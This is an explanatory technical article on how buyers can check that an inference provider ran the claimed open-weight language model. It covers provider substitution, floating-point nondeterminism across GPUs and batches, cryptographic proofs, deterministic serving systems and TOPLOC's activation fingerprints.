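# Lightweight checks that an untrusted provider ran the claimed language model

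## What must a buyer of model output check, and why not simply demand a proof?

The developer of an open-weight language model publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone with enough hardware can run it, but few people have that hardware. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of $550,000 to $1 million for the machines needed to run Kimi K3, a large open model. Most users therefore buy answers from a provider, a company that runs the model on its own graphics processors (GPUs) and returns text over the internet. The user sees the reply but not how the provider produced it.

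The provider can save money by running a smaller or compressed model, which needs fewer GPUs, while charging the same price. The buyer wants to know whether the reply came from the claimed model, meaning the weights, numerical precision, prompt and sampling settings that the provider says it used. Serving anything else is a substitution. The party that checks for substitution is the verifier, which may be the user, a platform that routes requests to many providers, or another node in a network of strangers' GPUs. Researchers have built several checks that need far less computation than a cryptographic proof. Each check applies to a particular point in the model's computation, so it helps to understand that computation first.

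### From prompt to answer

Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, has 64 layers. Each layer mixes information from earlier tokens into each vector, a step called attention, and multiplies the result by large matrices of weights. A token's vector at any stage in the stack is called its hidden state, or activation. After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the hidden state into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary.

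Logits do not yet pick a word. The software converts them into probabilities with a setting called the temperature, T:

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/T)

Here ℓᵢ is the logit of token i. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token, and at a temperature of zero the software, by convention, always picks that token ("greedy" decoding). Many services also discard unlikely tokens before drawing. A random number generator, started from a number called the sampling seed, then draws one token. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiFR* that the same logits and the same seed give the same token. The software appends the token to the text and repeats the process until the model produces an end token.

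The provider knows all the prompt's tokens in advance, so it processes them in one parallel pass, called prefill. Each token of the answer depends on the ones before it, so the provider generates the answer one token at a time, a phase called decode. It keeps some intermediate vectors for earlier tokens in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) explain in *TOPLOC* that decoding is slow because the GPU has to fetch the weights from its memory again at every step and spends much of its time waiting for them.

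The verifier can avoid this slowness because the finished answer is already known. A verifier who holds the weights can run the prompt and answer through the model together in one prefill pass and read the hidden states and logits at every position. Karvonen and colleagues put prefill throughput at three to five times that of decode, so this reference run, the verifier's own run of the claimed model, takes perhaps a quarter of the computing time the provider used.

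### What a provider can change

A provider can make substitutions at nearly every step just described. The crudest is to use different weights, which could come from a smaller model in the same family, an older version, or a fine-tuned copy (one trained further on other data). *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists subtler ways to save on the weights, such as skipping layers. Another on its list applies to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their sub-networks for each token. The provider can use fewer of these than the developer intended.

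Quantization stores a model's weights in fewer bits without changing its design. A model with 70 billion weights takes about 140 GB at 16 bits per weight and 35 GB at 4 bits, so it may fit on one GPU instead of two. Providers can compress the KV cache in the same way. Quantization is common and often sensible, and it becomes a substitution only when the provider advertises one precision and serves another.

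Other changes leave the weights untouched. A provider can put a hidden system prompt in front of the user's text, perhaps to favour its own commercial goals, or drop the early part of a long conversation. It can sample at another temperature or return a stored answer to a similar earlier question. It can also let a small model draft the tokens and skip the large model's check of them. The provider can do any of this on only a share of requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) mentions load balancing as one innocent-sounding motive for such partial substitution, with requests going to a less busy variant when the requested model is busy.

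The evidence suggests that a buyer would struggle to detect quantization by reading the answers closely. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the text of four models from the text of their 8-bit versions, with 10,000 training samples for each version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.65%, no better than chance. Earlier work with the same kind of classifier had reached about 98% between unrelated models and around 80% between larger and smaller models of one series, so cruder substitutions do change the style detectably. Asking the model what it is helps little. Models tend to give the name of their family and developer, but questions about size or quantization produced reliable answers less than 5% of the time, and a hidden system prompt can change even the name. Statistical tests that pool many answers work better than reading a single answer, but they require many queries.

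### Fraud and accident look alike from outside

A 2025 comparison shows why a failed check is not proof of dishonesty. Moonshot AI, the developer of the open-weight model Kimi K2, ran a project called K2 Vendor Verifier that compared outside vendors of the model with a reference implementation. It compared their tool calls, the structured requests that a model writes for other programs to carry out. Karvonen and colleagues report that some vendors reached only 61–72% similarity to the reference on rather coarse statistics, a large gap for what customers would take to be one product. Aggressive quantization, a faulty prompt template or a badly configured server could each cause such a gap, and a buyer cannot tell from the scores which one did.

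In the other case, nobody had a motive to cheat. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) disclosed that a bug in Anthropic's own service had kept the most likely tokens from being sampled. Nobody traced the bug for weeks. Users saw Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English prompts, and syntax errors in code. The weights were correct, and the error occurred after the model computed the logits, when the service chose a token. A check of hidden states alone would have found nothing wrong, because the model does compute those hidden states when it reads the faulty text.

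A check can show that an output departs from a specification, but explaining why requires other evidence. The specification also has to be complete. If the provider and buyer never agreed on a numerical precision or a temperature, no choice of either can count as a departure.

### False alarms and misses

A verifier can raise a false alarm by flagging an honest provider, or miss a cheating provider by letting it pass. Most checks test the null hypothesis that the provider is honest. Cai and colleagues define this as the provider's outputs following exactly the same probability distribution as the claimed model's for every prompt in the test. Karvonen and colleagues allow outputs to differ from the reference run as long as harmless numerical noise explains the difference. This looser version is the practical one, because honest runs on two GPUs rarely match to the last digit. But the verifier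 must then set a tolerance, and a wider tolerance means fewer false alarms and more misses.

The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on how common cheating is. If one provider in a hundred cheats, and a check catches every cheat but also flags 1% of honest providers, about half of all flags point at honest providers. That may be acceptable if a flag leads to a second look, but much less so if it costs the provider a deposit.

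Papers differ in how they name the two errors. Cai and colleagues follow the common convention, in which a false alarm is a "false positive" and a miss is a "false negative". The paper on SVIP, a scheme that tests hidden states with the help of a secret, uses "false negative" for flagging an honest provider, which makes sense if "positive" means that the computation passed. Readers therefore have to swap SVIP's two error rates before comparing them with rates that follow the common convention.

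### What a proof would guarantee, and what it costs

In principle, cryptography removes most of this uncertainty. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short value that binds the provider to those weights. It then sends each reply with a proof that the reply follows from those weights and the user's prompt. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing anything else about the weights. Solberg (2026) stresses in *Sable* that anyone can check such a proof later without holding the weights, and that the guarantee rests only on cryptographic assumptions, with no statistical threshold to tune.

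The obstacle has been the time it takes to generate a proof. The usual reference point is zkLLM, a system from 2024. Later papers report that it took 986 seconds to commit and 803 seconds to prove on Llama-2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, but they disagree about what these figures cover. Ong and colleagues took both as the time for a single token and estimated about 23 days plus 18 days for an answer of 2,000 tokens, an estimate that Karvonen and colleagues repeat. Solberg, citing zkLLM's own table of results, says that the 803 seconds covers 2,048 tokens, or about 0.4 seconds of proving per token, and that the commitment is made once per model. If Solberg is right, the estimate of weeks is wrong, but 13 minutes of proving for one text was still far too slow to attach a proof to every reply.

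Provers have become much faster since. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that it tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, roughly 17 billion of them active for each token. One H100 GPU proves about 110 tokens per second, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Computing the commitment takes about 39 minutes and is done once for some 16 million requests. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, and an ordinary processor checks it in 17 to 21 seconds. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to a comparison by Anthropic reported in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve's rate of 110 tokens per second depends on proving many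 requests together. For a single request with a 1,024-token prompt, Merbaum and colleagues report that proving one next token takes 58.8 seconds.

Solberg's own system, Sable, proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. It gives up zero knowledge, which matters little when the weights are public. In exchange, the proof covers every generated token and the sampling, whereas FlashProve by default checks only one token, the model's top choice after the given text.

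These results are impressive, but proving a computation still takes far more time than running it. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve needs about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary serving software, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. That baseline is prompt processing, which takes less GPU time per token than decoding, so the ratio would be lower against ordinary decoding. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference it covers, and about 90 times as long as inference on a well-tuned 8-bit server. At public GPU prices, the proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, while the computation itself costs a little over a tenth of a cent.

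A bigger difficulty than price may be that both systems prove statements about an integer version of the model, while GPUs normally serve models in floating point. Proofs need exact arithmetic and floating point rounds, so the two versions produce different text. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point serving matched FlashProve's integer model at every token. In Solberg's tests on Qwen2.5-32B, the integer model's top token agreed with the 16-bit model's at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity (a measure of prediction error on text) was 8.3% higher. On two newer Qwen models, the integer version stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the original on two standard benchmarks, so the loss can be small in practice. But a provider that offers proofs has to serve the integer model, so a buyer worried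 about undisclosed quantization gets disclosed quantization instead. Song regards this mismatch as more fundamental than the price, and proposes proofs about random samples of the floating-point computation instead.

Another exact method has less overhead but requires the user to do some of the work. In Maverick, a protocol by Merbaum and colleagues that shares its name with a Meta model, the server performs the large matrix multiplications and returns the results. The user's machine checks them and computes the remaining steps itself. To check a claim that y = Mx, it picks a random vector r, computes rᵀM in advance, and then compares (rᵀM)x with rᵀy. Over a fast network connection, a desktop computer with a 16 GB GPU obtained 24 to 33 checked tokens per second from the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4. The provider has almost no overhead, but it still has to run the multiplications in integers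 and send far more data than the text alone.

For an open-weight model, a full proof offers little benefit for the computation it requires. Hiding the weights has no value when anyone can download them. A verifier who has downloaded them can repeat the computation with a fraction of the original resources, and only for a sample of requests. The proof's remaining advantages are that it is exact and can be checked without a GPU. Lighter checks are inexact, and they differ mainly in what the verifier must have and what the provider must supply. Some need log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens, but four of the eleven services that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025 returned none.

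| Family of checks | What the verifier needs | What the provider sends besides the text |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of activations | The weights, for a reference run | A fingerprint of its hidden states |
| Secret tests on hidden states | Small trained networks and a secret; no run of the large model | Values computed from its hidden states |
| Comparison of tokens under a shared seed | The weights and the sampling seed | Nothing |
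| Random re-running with penalties | The weights, for a share of requests, and a deposit or payment to withhold | Depends on the scheme |
| Comparison of log-probabilities | Reference values from the claimed model | Log-probabilities |
| Statistical tests on text | Sample answers from a trusted copy of the claimed model | Nothing |

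## Why do two honest runs of the same model disagree?

The numerical noise that a verifier must tolerate comes from how computers store and add numbers. Most differences between runs are far too small to affect the output, but occasionally one changes a token, and the two answers diverge from there.

### Why the order of addition matters

GPUs usually hold a model's numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation. Each number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a mantissa that holds its leading digits:

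value = (−1)^sign × 1.mantissa × 2^exponent

Many open models use bf16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the mantissa. The seven mantissa bits give 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. Between 256 and 512 these values are 2 apart, so bf16 can hold 256 and 258 but not 257. When a result falls exactly halfway between two values, the standard rule picks the one whose last mantissa bit is zero, so 257 rounds to 256.

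Suppose a program adds 1 to 256 twice. Each addition gives 257, which rounds back to 256, so the total stays at 256. If the program adds the two ones first, it computes 256 + 2 = 258, which needs no rounding.

In practice, GPUs reduce the effect by keeping running totals in 32 bits and rounding to bf16 at the end. The order of addition can still change the 32-bit totals very slightly, which can make the final result round to a neighbouring bf16 value. A large model has many chances for this to happen, since each entry of a matrix product is a sum of thousands of terms.

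### What changes the order

The most common cause is a change in the number of requests the provider processes together. Providers group different customers' requests into a batch so that the GPU fetches the weights once for all of them. The batch size can change the order in which the GPU adds the numbers for one request, even though the other customers' text never enters the sum. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a GPU adds four numbers, a, b, c and d, for each request. With one request in the batch, the software splits the sum over two processors to keep both busy and computes (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, there are enough sums to keep both processors busy without splitting any, so the software computes ((a + b) + c) + d. If a is 256 and the others are 1, rounding in bf16 gives 258 the first way and 256 the second.

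In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) attributes the differences mainly to varying server load, which changes the batch size. Many engineers had blamed processors that finish in an unpredictable order, but according to the post, a typical pass through a model contains no additions whose order depends on which processor finishes first.

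Batch size also affects the choice of kernel, the GPU program that carries out one operation. Serving engines, the software that runs models for many users, often have several kernels for the same operation and pick one to suit the batch. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *DETENT*, found that two settings of one attention kernel disagreed on 31 of 32 log-probabilities, but 18 settings of a kernel for mixture-of-experts layers matched the reference setting bit for bit. Nothing in the source code distinguished the two cases, so the difference could only be found by measurement.

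Two honest runs can also disagree because they split the tokens differently between prefill and decode. Xin and colleagues note that an engine groups its sums differently when it prefills 100 tokens and then decodes 50 than when it prefills all 150. A verifier's reference run prefills all 150, so its results can differ from the provider's even on identical machines.

Different GPU types add further disagreement. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used one tuning program to find the fastest kernel settings on three NVIDIA GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100. The program chose the same settings on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. Tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, also handle intermediate digits differently across GPU generations, and NVIDIA does not officially document these differences.

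When a model is too large for one GPU, several GPUs each compute part of a sum and then combine the parts in a step called all-reduce. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) points out that the classic ring-shaped version of this step adds the parts in an order that depends on a token's position in the batch. The order doesn't affect the result with two GPUs, because a + b equals b + a even in floating point, but it can change the result with four or eight.

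Attention has several interchangeable implementations, and the amount of run-to-run variation depends on which one is used. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests of three implementations in SGLang, an open-source serving engine, with the 8-billion-weight model Qwen3-8B. In the hardest test, 50 trials gave 18, 10 and 13 distinct outputs for the three. Repeated runs can differ even without batching. In *BLOCKLOCK*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) sent an H100 one request at a time and still got different texts. The variation disappeared when they switched off the default attention code.

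Honest runs of mixture-of-experts models can also disagree because of routing. A small network called a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts are nearly tied for the last place, a rounding difference can swap one for the other, which changes the hidden state much more than rounding alone would. Some designs also limit how many tokens an expert accepts and drop the rest, so other customers' requests can affect which tokens are dropped. Fixing the order of addition would not prevent this. Nor would it stop other requests from affecting results in some 8-bit formats, which, as Xin and colleagues note, compute one scaling factor for a whole batch.

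Some disagreement comes from differences in the prompt rather than in the numerical computation. The standard prompt template for Meta's Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When Cooper and colleagues ran tests past midnight, the date change made outputs diverge between GPUs for up to 37.6% of prompts, where otherwise none would have. They had to hold the date constant before they could measure the hardware's effect. A verifier who overlooks such a detail could accuse an honest provider of cheating.

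### How one token separates two answers

With greedy decoding, a rounding difference changes the text only if it changes which token has the highest logit. Qi and colleagues found one such case at the 280th token of an answer. A logit's drop from 24.625 to 24.5, the smallest change bf16 can represent at that size, reversed the ranking of two tokens, and the rest of the text differed.

Cooper and colleagues turned this into a simple model. They call the gap between the best and second-best logits the margin, g, and the change in that gap between two GPUs the shift, Δ. The token can flip only where the shift is larger than the margin. Models are usually confident, with a median margin of 4 to 19, but about 1% of positions lie within 0.1 of a tie. Near zero, the share of positions with a margin below x is roughly ρx, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17. Only half of the shifts push towards the other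 token, so the chance of a flip at each token is about

p ≈ ½ × ρ × (average size of Δ)

and an answer of L tokens diverges somewhere with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ.

In ordinary bf16 serving, the median shift between GPU types was 0.063. If we take that as the average and set ρ to 0.1, p is about 0.003. A 300-token answer would then diverge 61% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer 96%. Cooper and colleagues' full version of the calculation overestimated the measured rates by a factor of about 1.5 at the median, which is close for so simple a model. The calculation also shows why better precision alone never quite solves the problem, since cutting noise tenfold cuts flips only tenfold.

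Measured rates of disagreement are high. Cooper and colleagues used greedy decoding to test three models of 3 to 8 billion weights on four sets of mathematics and science questions. Depending on the model and the set, between 31% and 100% of questions produced different tokens on at least one pair of GPU types. On a single GPU, changing only the batch altered up to 25% of outputs. Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt 1,000 times with greedy decoding and received 80 distinct answers. According to msuiche's *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, these answers agreed for their first 102 tokens.

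Once two outputs diverge, they rarely match again. Gond and colleagues generated 512-token answers with Llama-3.1-8B, first one request at a time and then under normal load. In most cases, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference. For most requests, the next matching stretch was close to zero tokens long, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones.

A verifier who compared finished texts would therefore often accuse honest providers. When Xin and colleagues ran 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of load, the text changed on 790 problems for one model and 484 for another. The final answer changed on only 33 and 16, respectively. Comparing final answers would cause fewer false alarms, but it would do little to detect a slightly compressed model, which also gets most of them right.

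The solution is to run the reference model on the provider's tokens instead of letting it generate its own. The hidden states and logits at each position are then computed from the same prefix the provider had. If rounding flipped a token on the provider's machine, the reference run shows a narrow margin at that position and continues from the token the provider chose, so the disagreement stays at that position. All the checks that re-run the model rely on this, whether they compare hidden states or the tokens themselves, as the calibrated token scores in a later section do.

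Small differences remain at nearly every position. In reinforcement learning, a training program recomputes the probabilities of text that a serving engine has just produced, much as a verifier would. Using ordinary software on Llama-3.1-8B, Xin and colleagues found that the recomputed values matched bit for bit on only 1.0% to 47.7% of tokens. A verifier who demanded exact equality from a provider running such software would reject almost every honest answer.

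### Can the noise be removed?

One way to reduce the noise is LayerCast, an earlier method that stores weights in 16 bits but computes in 32. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, it cut the share of questions that produced different tokens on different GPU types to 0.51% or less. That would work well for a check that compares tokens, but it would barely help one that compares exact internal values, because the margins still matched to the last bit at only 2% to 4% of positions.

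The other approach is to use a batch-invariant kernel, which adds a request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. In the example above, it would always compute (a + b) + (c + d). This slows inference because the engine can no longer choose the fastest order for each batch. According to LMSYS, the first such kernels, from Thinking Machines Lab, made inference 61.5% slower, and SGLang's version reduced the slowdown to 34.35% on average for its two faster attention implementations.

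Those figures come from small models, and later measurements on larger ones are less favourable. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on a 235-billion-weight model, batch-invariant kernels lengthened one decode step for 32 requests from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds. Gond and colleagues found that when one request in a batch of 11 needed a reproducible answer, total throughput fell by 56%, because all 11 had to go through the slower kernels.

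Four systems from 2026 try to keep the fast kernels. LLM-42, by Gond and colleagues, generates tokens normally and then replays them in a pass of fixed size, which always adds in the same order. If a token differs, the engine discards everything after the last match and continues from there. It also replaces the stored intermediate vectors with those from the replay, so that hidden differences do not carry forward. Longer replays use the GPU better but waste more work after a mismatch. The engine recomputed 6.8% of tokens with 32-token replays and 46.4% with 256-token replays.

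LLM-42 adds the least overhead when few requests need reproducible answers. A verifier who checks at random needs all answers to be reproducible. If the verifier flagged only some requests, the provider would know which ones to treat honestly. Xin and colleagues moved LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang and tested it with every request needing reproducibility. Its median response time was about four to five times that of their own system, Detent.

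CoRun, by Zhao and colleagues, relies on a weaker property that most standard kernels already have. A request gets the same result in any position in a batch, as long as the batch keeps the same shape. CoRun therefore processes each prompt alone and pads every decode batch with dummy entries to a fixed size, which was 256 in their tests. This works well on a busy server, but with only one active request, CoRun was slower than batch-invariant kernels once the batch had more than 64 places.

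BlockLock, by Qi and colleagues, processes several prompts together. Its main version gives each prompt a row of fixed width and keeps the request that must be reproducible in the same row every time. The kernels therefore only need to give the same result when they repeat the same calculation on the same shape. With four requests at a time, this version took 5.4% to 6.9% longer than vLLM, a widely used engine, in its normal mode. The slowdown depends on how well the prompts fit their rows. In a separate test on one group of code-editing requests, it took 43.5% longer than ordinary batching.

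According to Detent, many fast kernels are batch-invariant on their own, and results vary because the engine switches between kernels as the batch changes. Detent finds the few values through which the batch affects the choice of kernel and holds them constant while the server runs. An automatic search picks the best constants for the expected traffic beforehand. On two models spread over four H100s, each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as in normal serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the engines' own deterministic modes. If the traffic changes, the constants may no longer suit it. In the worst case tested, responses took 4.17 times as long as with the right constants.

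| Method | Cost compared with normal serving | Test conditions | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang's deterministic mode, 2025 | 34% longer on average | Qwen3-8B, one GPU | LMSYS |
| vLLM's batch-invariant kernels | 4.6 times as long per decode step | Qwen3-235B, 32 requests | Zhao and colleagues |
| CoRun | 1.7 times as long per decode step | Qwen3-235B, 32 requests | Zhao and colleagues |
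| LLM-42 | 3% longer median response time | Llama-3.1-8B, 2% of requests reproducible | Gond and colleagues |
| BlockLock | 5.4–6.9% longer | Qwen3-8B and 14B, four requests | Qi and colleagues |
| Detent | 1.04–1.17 times as long per token | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B, four GPUs | Xin and colleagues |

Each team chose its own workload and mostly tested its own system, so these figures can't be used to rank the systems. BlockLock's results also cover only dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Still, the best figures suggest that speed is no longer the main objection to reproducible serving.

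### What the guarantees cover

The larger limitation is that nearly all these guarantees apply to only one installation. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover other GPU types, kernel versions, number formats or ways of splitting the model across GPUs. BlockLock has similar limits and also requires the batch size to stay the same. Detent's guarantee holds for one engine version, one hardware setup and one set of constants, and retuning it may change the text. LLM-42 addresses only differences that arise on a single GPU type.

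Cooper and colleagues' system, ReproFuse, can reproduce results across GPU types. It avoids tensor cores, performs the main matrix multiplications with simpler instructions whose results the floating-point standard fixes exactly, and adds numbers in an order that depends only on the size of the matrices. Seven test multiplications gave identical bits on the A100, L40S and H100. Attention still runs on ordinary kernels, which produced a different token on the H100 for one question in the whole evaluation. ReproFuse was 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, but LayerCast is slow, and nobody has yet shown that ReproFuse works on chips from manufacturers other than Nvidia.

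### Exact equality or a tolerance

A designer of checks can therefore prescribe the whole stack and demand exact equality. Every provider and verifier must then use the same GPU type, number of GPUs, engine version and settings, and the same sampling seed if the temperature is above zero. Detent shows that this can work with a reference run that takes little compute. In Xin and colleagues' tests on three models, all 512 sampled answers per model matched bit for bit when the same kernels processed the finished text again. Without noise, the check would detect even mild quantization as soon as it changed a single bit of the compared values. EigenAI, which audits answers by running them again, uses this approach. However, an honest provider with different GPUs cannot take part, and one that updates its software without notice fails the check.

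The alternative is to accept any hardware and allow a tolerance, as TOPLOC does with its thresholds. This suits an open market or a network of strangers' machines much better. But the tolerance has to cover the largest difference that honest hardware produces, so the check will miss a substitution that changes the compared values by less than that.

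## How does a hash of activations show which model processed a text?

Along with its text, a provider can send a summary of the model's hidden states. Every weight in the model and every token of the prompt can affect the last layer's hidden states, so a smaller model or a hidden instruction changes them. The verifier computes its own hidden states in a reference run and compares them with the summary. The full hidden states would take too much space to send. Ong and colleagues calculate that the last-layer states for 100,000 queries of 4,096 tokens each on Llama-3.1-70B would fill 6.7 terabytes.

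The usual way to shorten data for comparison is a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. Identical files always give the same hash, but changing a single bit of a file changes about half the bits of its hash, so comparing hashes shows whether two files are identical but not how similar they are. Since honest runs rarely match bit for bit, a check based on such a hash would fail almost every honest provider. *EigenAI* (2026), the paper on the auditing service mentioned earlier, gives this as its reason for enforcing bit-level reproducibility.

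Rounding the values before hashing doesn't solve the problem. If the provider rounds to whole numbers, 2.49 and 2.51 still become 2 and 3, and among thousands of values some will always lie close to a boundary.

A locality-sensitive hash gives similar inputs the same output more often than dissimilar ones. *TENNOR* (2026) states the standard definition. Let d be a measure of distance, and draw a function h at random from a family of hash functions. The family is (r, c·r, p₁, p₂)-sensitive if, for any two inputs p and q:

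- if d(p, q) ≤ r, then Pr[h(p) = h(q)] ≥ p₁
- if d(p, q) > c·r, then Pr[h(p) = h(q)] ≤ p₂

The family is useful when p₁ is larger than p₂. Ong and colleagues call their method, TOPLOC, a locality-sensitive hash, but it fits this definition only loosely because two honest runs often produce different fingerprints. The verifier uses a fingerprint to measure how far apart the two sets of hidden states are.

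### How TOPLOC builds and checks a fingerprint

TOPLOC comes mainly from Prime Intellect, a company that trains models on GPUs contributed by strangers. After every 32 new tokens, the provider's software picks the 128 largest values, ignoring sign, from the last layer's hidden states. It records each value and its position in the list of hidden-state values. It also records one such set for the prompt.

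An index takes four bytes and a value takes two, so storing 128 pairs directly would take 768 bytes. TOPLOC reduces this to 258 bytes by leaving the indices out. It finds a polynomial that returns the right value at each index and sends only the polynomial's coefficients. A verifier who runs the same model will find nearly the same indices, and so knows where to evaluate the polynomial.

The polynomial uses modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. All the numbers stay whole, so the encoding adds no rounding errors of its own. A small example with a modulus of 7 shows the steps. Suppose the three largest values are 3, 5 and 1, at indices 8, 16 and 4. Dividing the indices by 7 leaves remainders of 1, 2 and 4. The provider needs a polynomial ax² + bx + c that passes through the points (1, 3), (2, 5) and (4, 1), which gives three equations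 modulo 7:

a + b + c = 3

4a + 2b + c = 5

16a + 4b + c = 1

The solution is a = 1, b = 6 and c = 3, so the polynomial is x² + 6x + 3. At x = 4, for instance, it gives 16 + 24 + 3 = 43, which leaves 1 after division by 7. The provider sends the coefficients 1, 6 and 3 together with the modulus.

Suppose that rounding gives the verifier a 2 at index 4 where the provider had a 1. A polynomial fitted to the verifier's values would be 2x + 1, whose coefficients are very different from the provider's even though two of the three values agree. The verifier therefore evaluates the provider's polynomial at its own remainders instead of comparing coefficients. It gets 3, 5 and 1, so only the last value differs from its own, and only by 1. If the verifier's third-largest value is at index 5 instead of index 4, the polynomial returns 2 there, which is unrelated to any of the provider's values.

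The method fails if two indices leave the same remainder, as 8 and 1 do modulo 7, because the polynomial can't return two values at one point. TOPLOC therefore starts with 65,536 as the modulus for the indices and lowers it until all 128 remainders differ. In Ong and colleagues' simulation with random indices, the first attempt succeeded 88% of the time. The 128 coefficients take two bytes each and the modulus takes another two, which makes 258 bytes in total.

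In its reference run, the verifier picks its own 128 largest values for each stretch of 32 tokens and reads the provider's values off the polynomial. It then splits each pair of values into exponent and mantissa. If the exponents differ, the pair counts as an exponent mismatch. If they agree, the verifier records how many steps apart the mantissas are, out of the 128 steps that bf16 allows. For bf16, the fingerprint fails if any of these conditions holds:

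- more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ
- the mean mantissa difference is above 10
- the median mantissa difference is above 8

If an index appears in only one of the two sets, the exponents usually don't match, because the polynomial's value at that index is arbitrary.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the fingerprint takes about 8 bytes per token, roughly a thousandth the size of the full hidden state. The polynomial accounts for only a factor of three in that reduction. The rest comes from keeping only 128 values for every 32 tokens, so the method depends on those values being reproducible and informative.

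### Why the largest values are stable

A hidden state is a running total to which each layer adds its result. Rounding causes the largest relative error when these terms nearly cancel. Near 100, neighbouring bf16 values are 0.5 apart. Suppose one entry is the sum of 100 and −100, and a different order of addition turns the 100 into 100.5. The sum changes from 0 to 0.5, which has a very different exponent. If both terms were 100 instead, the same error would change the sum from 200 to 200.5, which bf16 rounds back to 200. Small entries often result from such cancellations, which cannot produce large entries.

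Ong and colleagues tested this on 2,000 queries with Llama-3.1-8B, looking at the 2,048th generated token so that errors had time to build up. Exponents matched exactly for 99.5% of the 128 largest values, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096 values. Exponents were off by 100 or more, a sign of cancellation, about 16,000 times in the full set but only once among the 128 largest values. Nearly all of these large errors were in the smaller half of the values.

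An ordinary hash would be unreliable even for these stable values, because it matches only if all of them do. If each exponent has a 0.5% chance of differing and the differences are independent, all 128 agree only about half the time. The verifier therefore has to count mismatches and allow some.

Mantissa errors grew moderately with the length of the answer, because each new token draws on stored vectors that already contain errors. Using the top 128 values is also a compromise. Values near the cut-off can make the top set in one run and miss it in another. A larger set makes these borderline values a smaller share of the total, but also includes smaller, noisier values.

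### What the claim of 100% accuracy covers

Ong and colleagues report that TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or precision in their tests and never flagged an honest run. They generated 512 tokens for each of 400 prompts with three models of 8 to 10 billion weights: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9b and Prime Intellect's own INTELLECT-1. The provider and verifier each used an A100, an RTX 4090 (a consumer GPU) or a pair of RTX 4090s, and every combination was tested. Separate tests paired three implementations of attention, and others added Llama-3.1-70B.

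| Comparison | Exponent mismatches out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Honest, different GPUs | at most 20 |
| Honest, different attention implementations | at most 28 |
| TOPLOC's limit | 38 |
| Hidden prompt to praise tacos | at least 67 |
| Hidden prompt to avoid homelessness and poverty | at least 74 |
| Hidden prompt to advertise a vitamin mix | at least 95 |
| Different model | at least 125 |

The gap between 28 and 67 is wide, and the prompt about tacos was only three words long. The worst honest result occurred both when the provider and verifier used the same attention software, FlashAttention 2, and when they used different software. Matching the software does not remove the noise, since the provider still decodes one token at a time while the verifier prefills.

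The lack of false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems, because Ong and colleagues chose the limits after examining the errors in these same honest runs, which were therefore bound to pass. Even with new data, seeing no false alarms in 1,200 answers (400 prompts on each of three models) could not rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.25%. That rate would matter if a network checked thousands of answers a day and fined providers for each failure.

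The claim about precision is also limited, because the test compared only 16-bit with 32-bit computation. A provider that claimed 32 bits and used 16 always failed, while one that claimed 16 and used 32 passed, which is harmless. But buyers have most reason to fear a provider that claims 16 bits and uses 8 or 4. For fp8, an 8-bit floating-point format, Ong and colleagues found in preliminary tests that the margin was small, and they suspect that the check would be reliable only if both sides used the same type of GPU and attention software. They did not test compression of the KV cache.

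They say that slightly rewording the prompt or lightly fine-tuning the model would also be hard to detect, because the largest values may shift too little to exceed the limits. The fingerprint shows only that the claimed model processed the text, not that it generated it. A later section discusses this gap.

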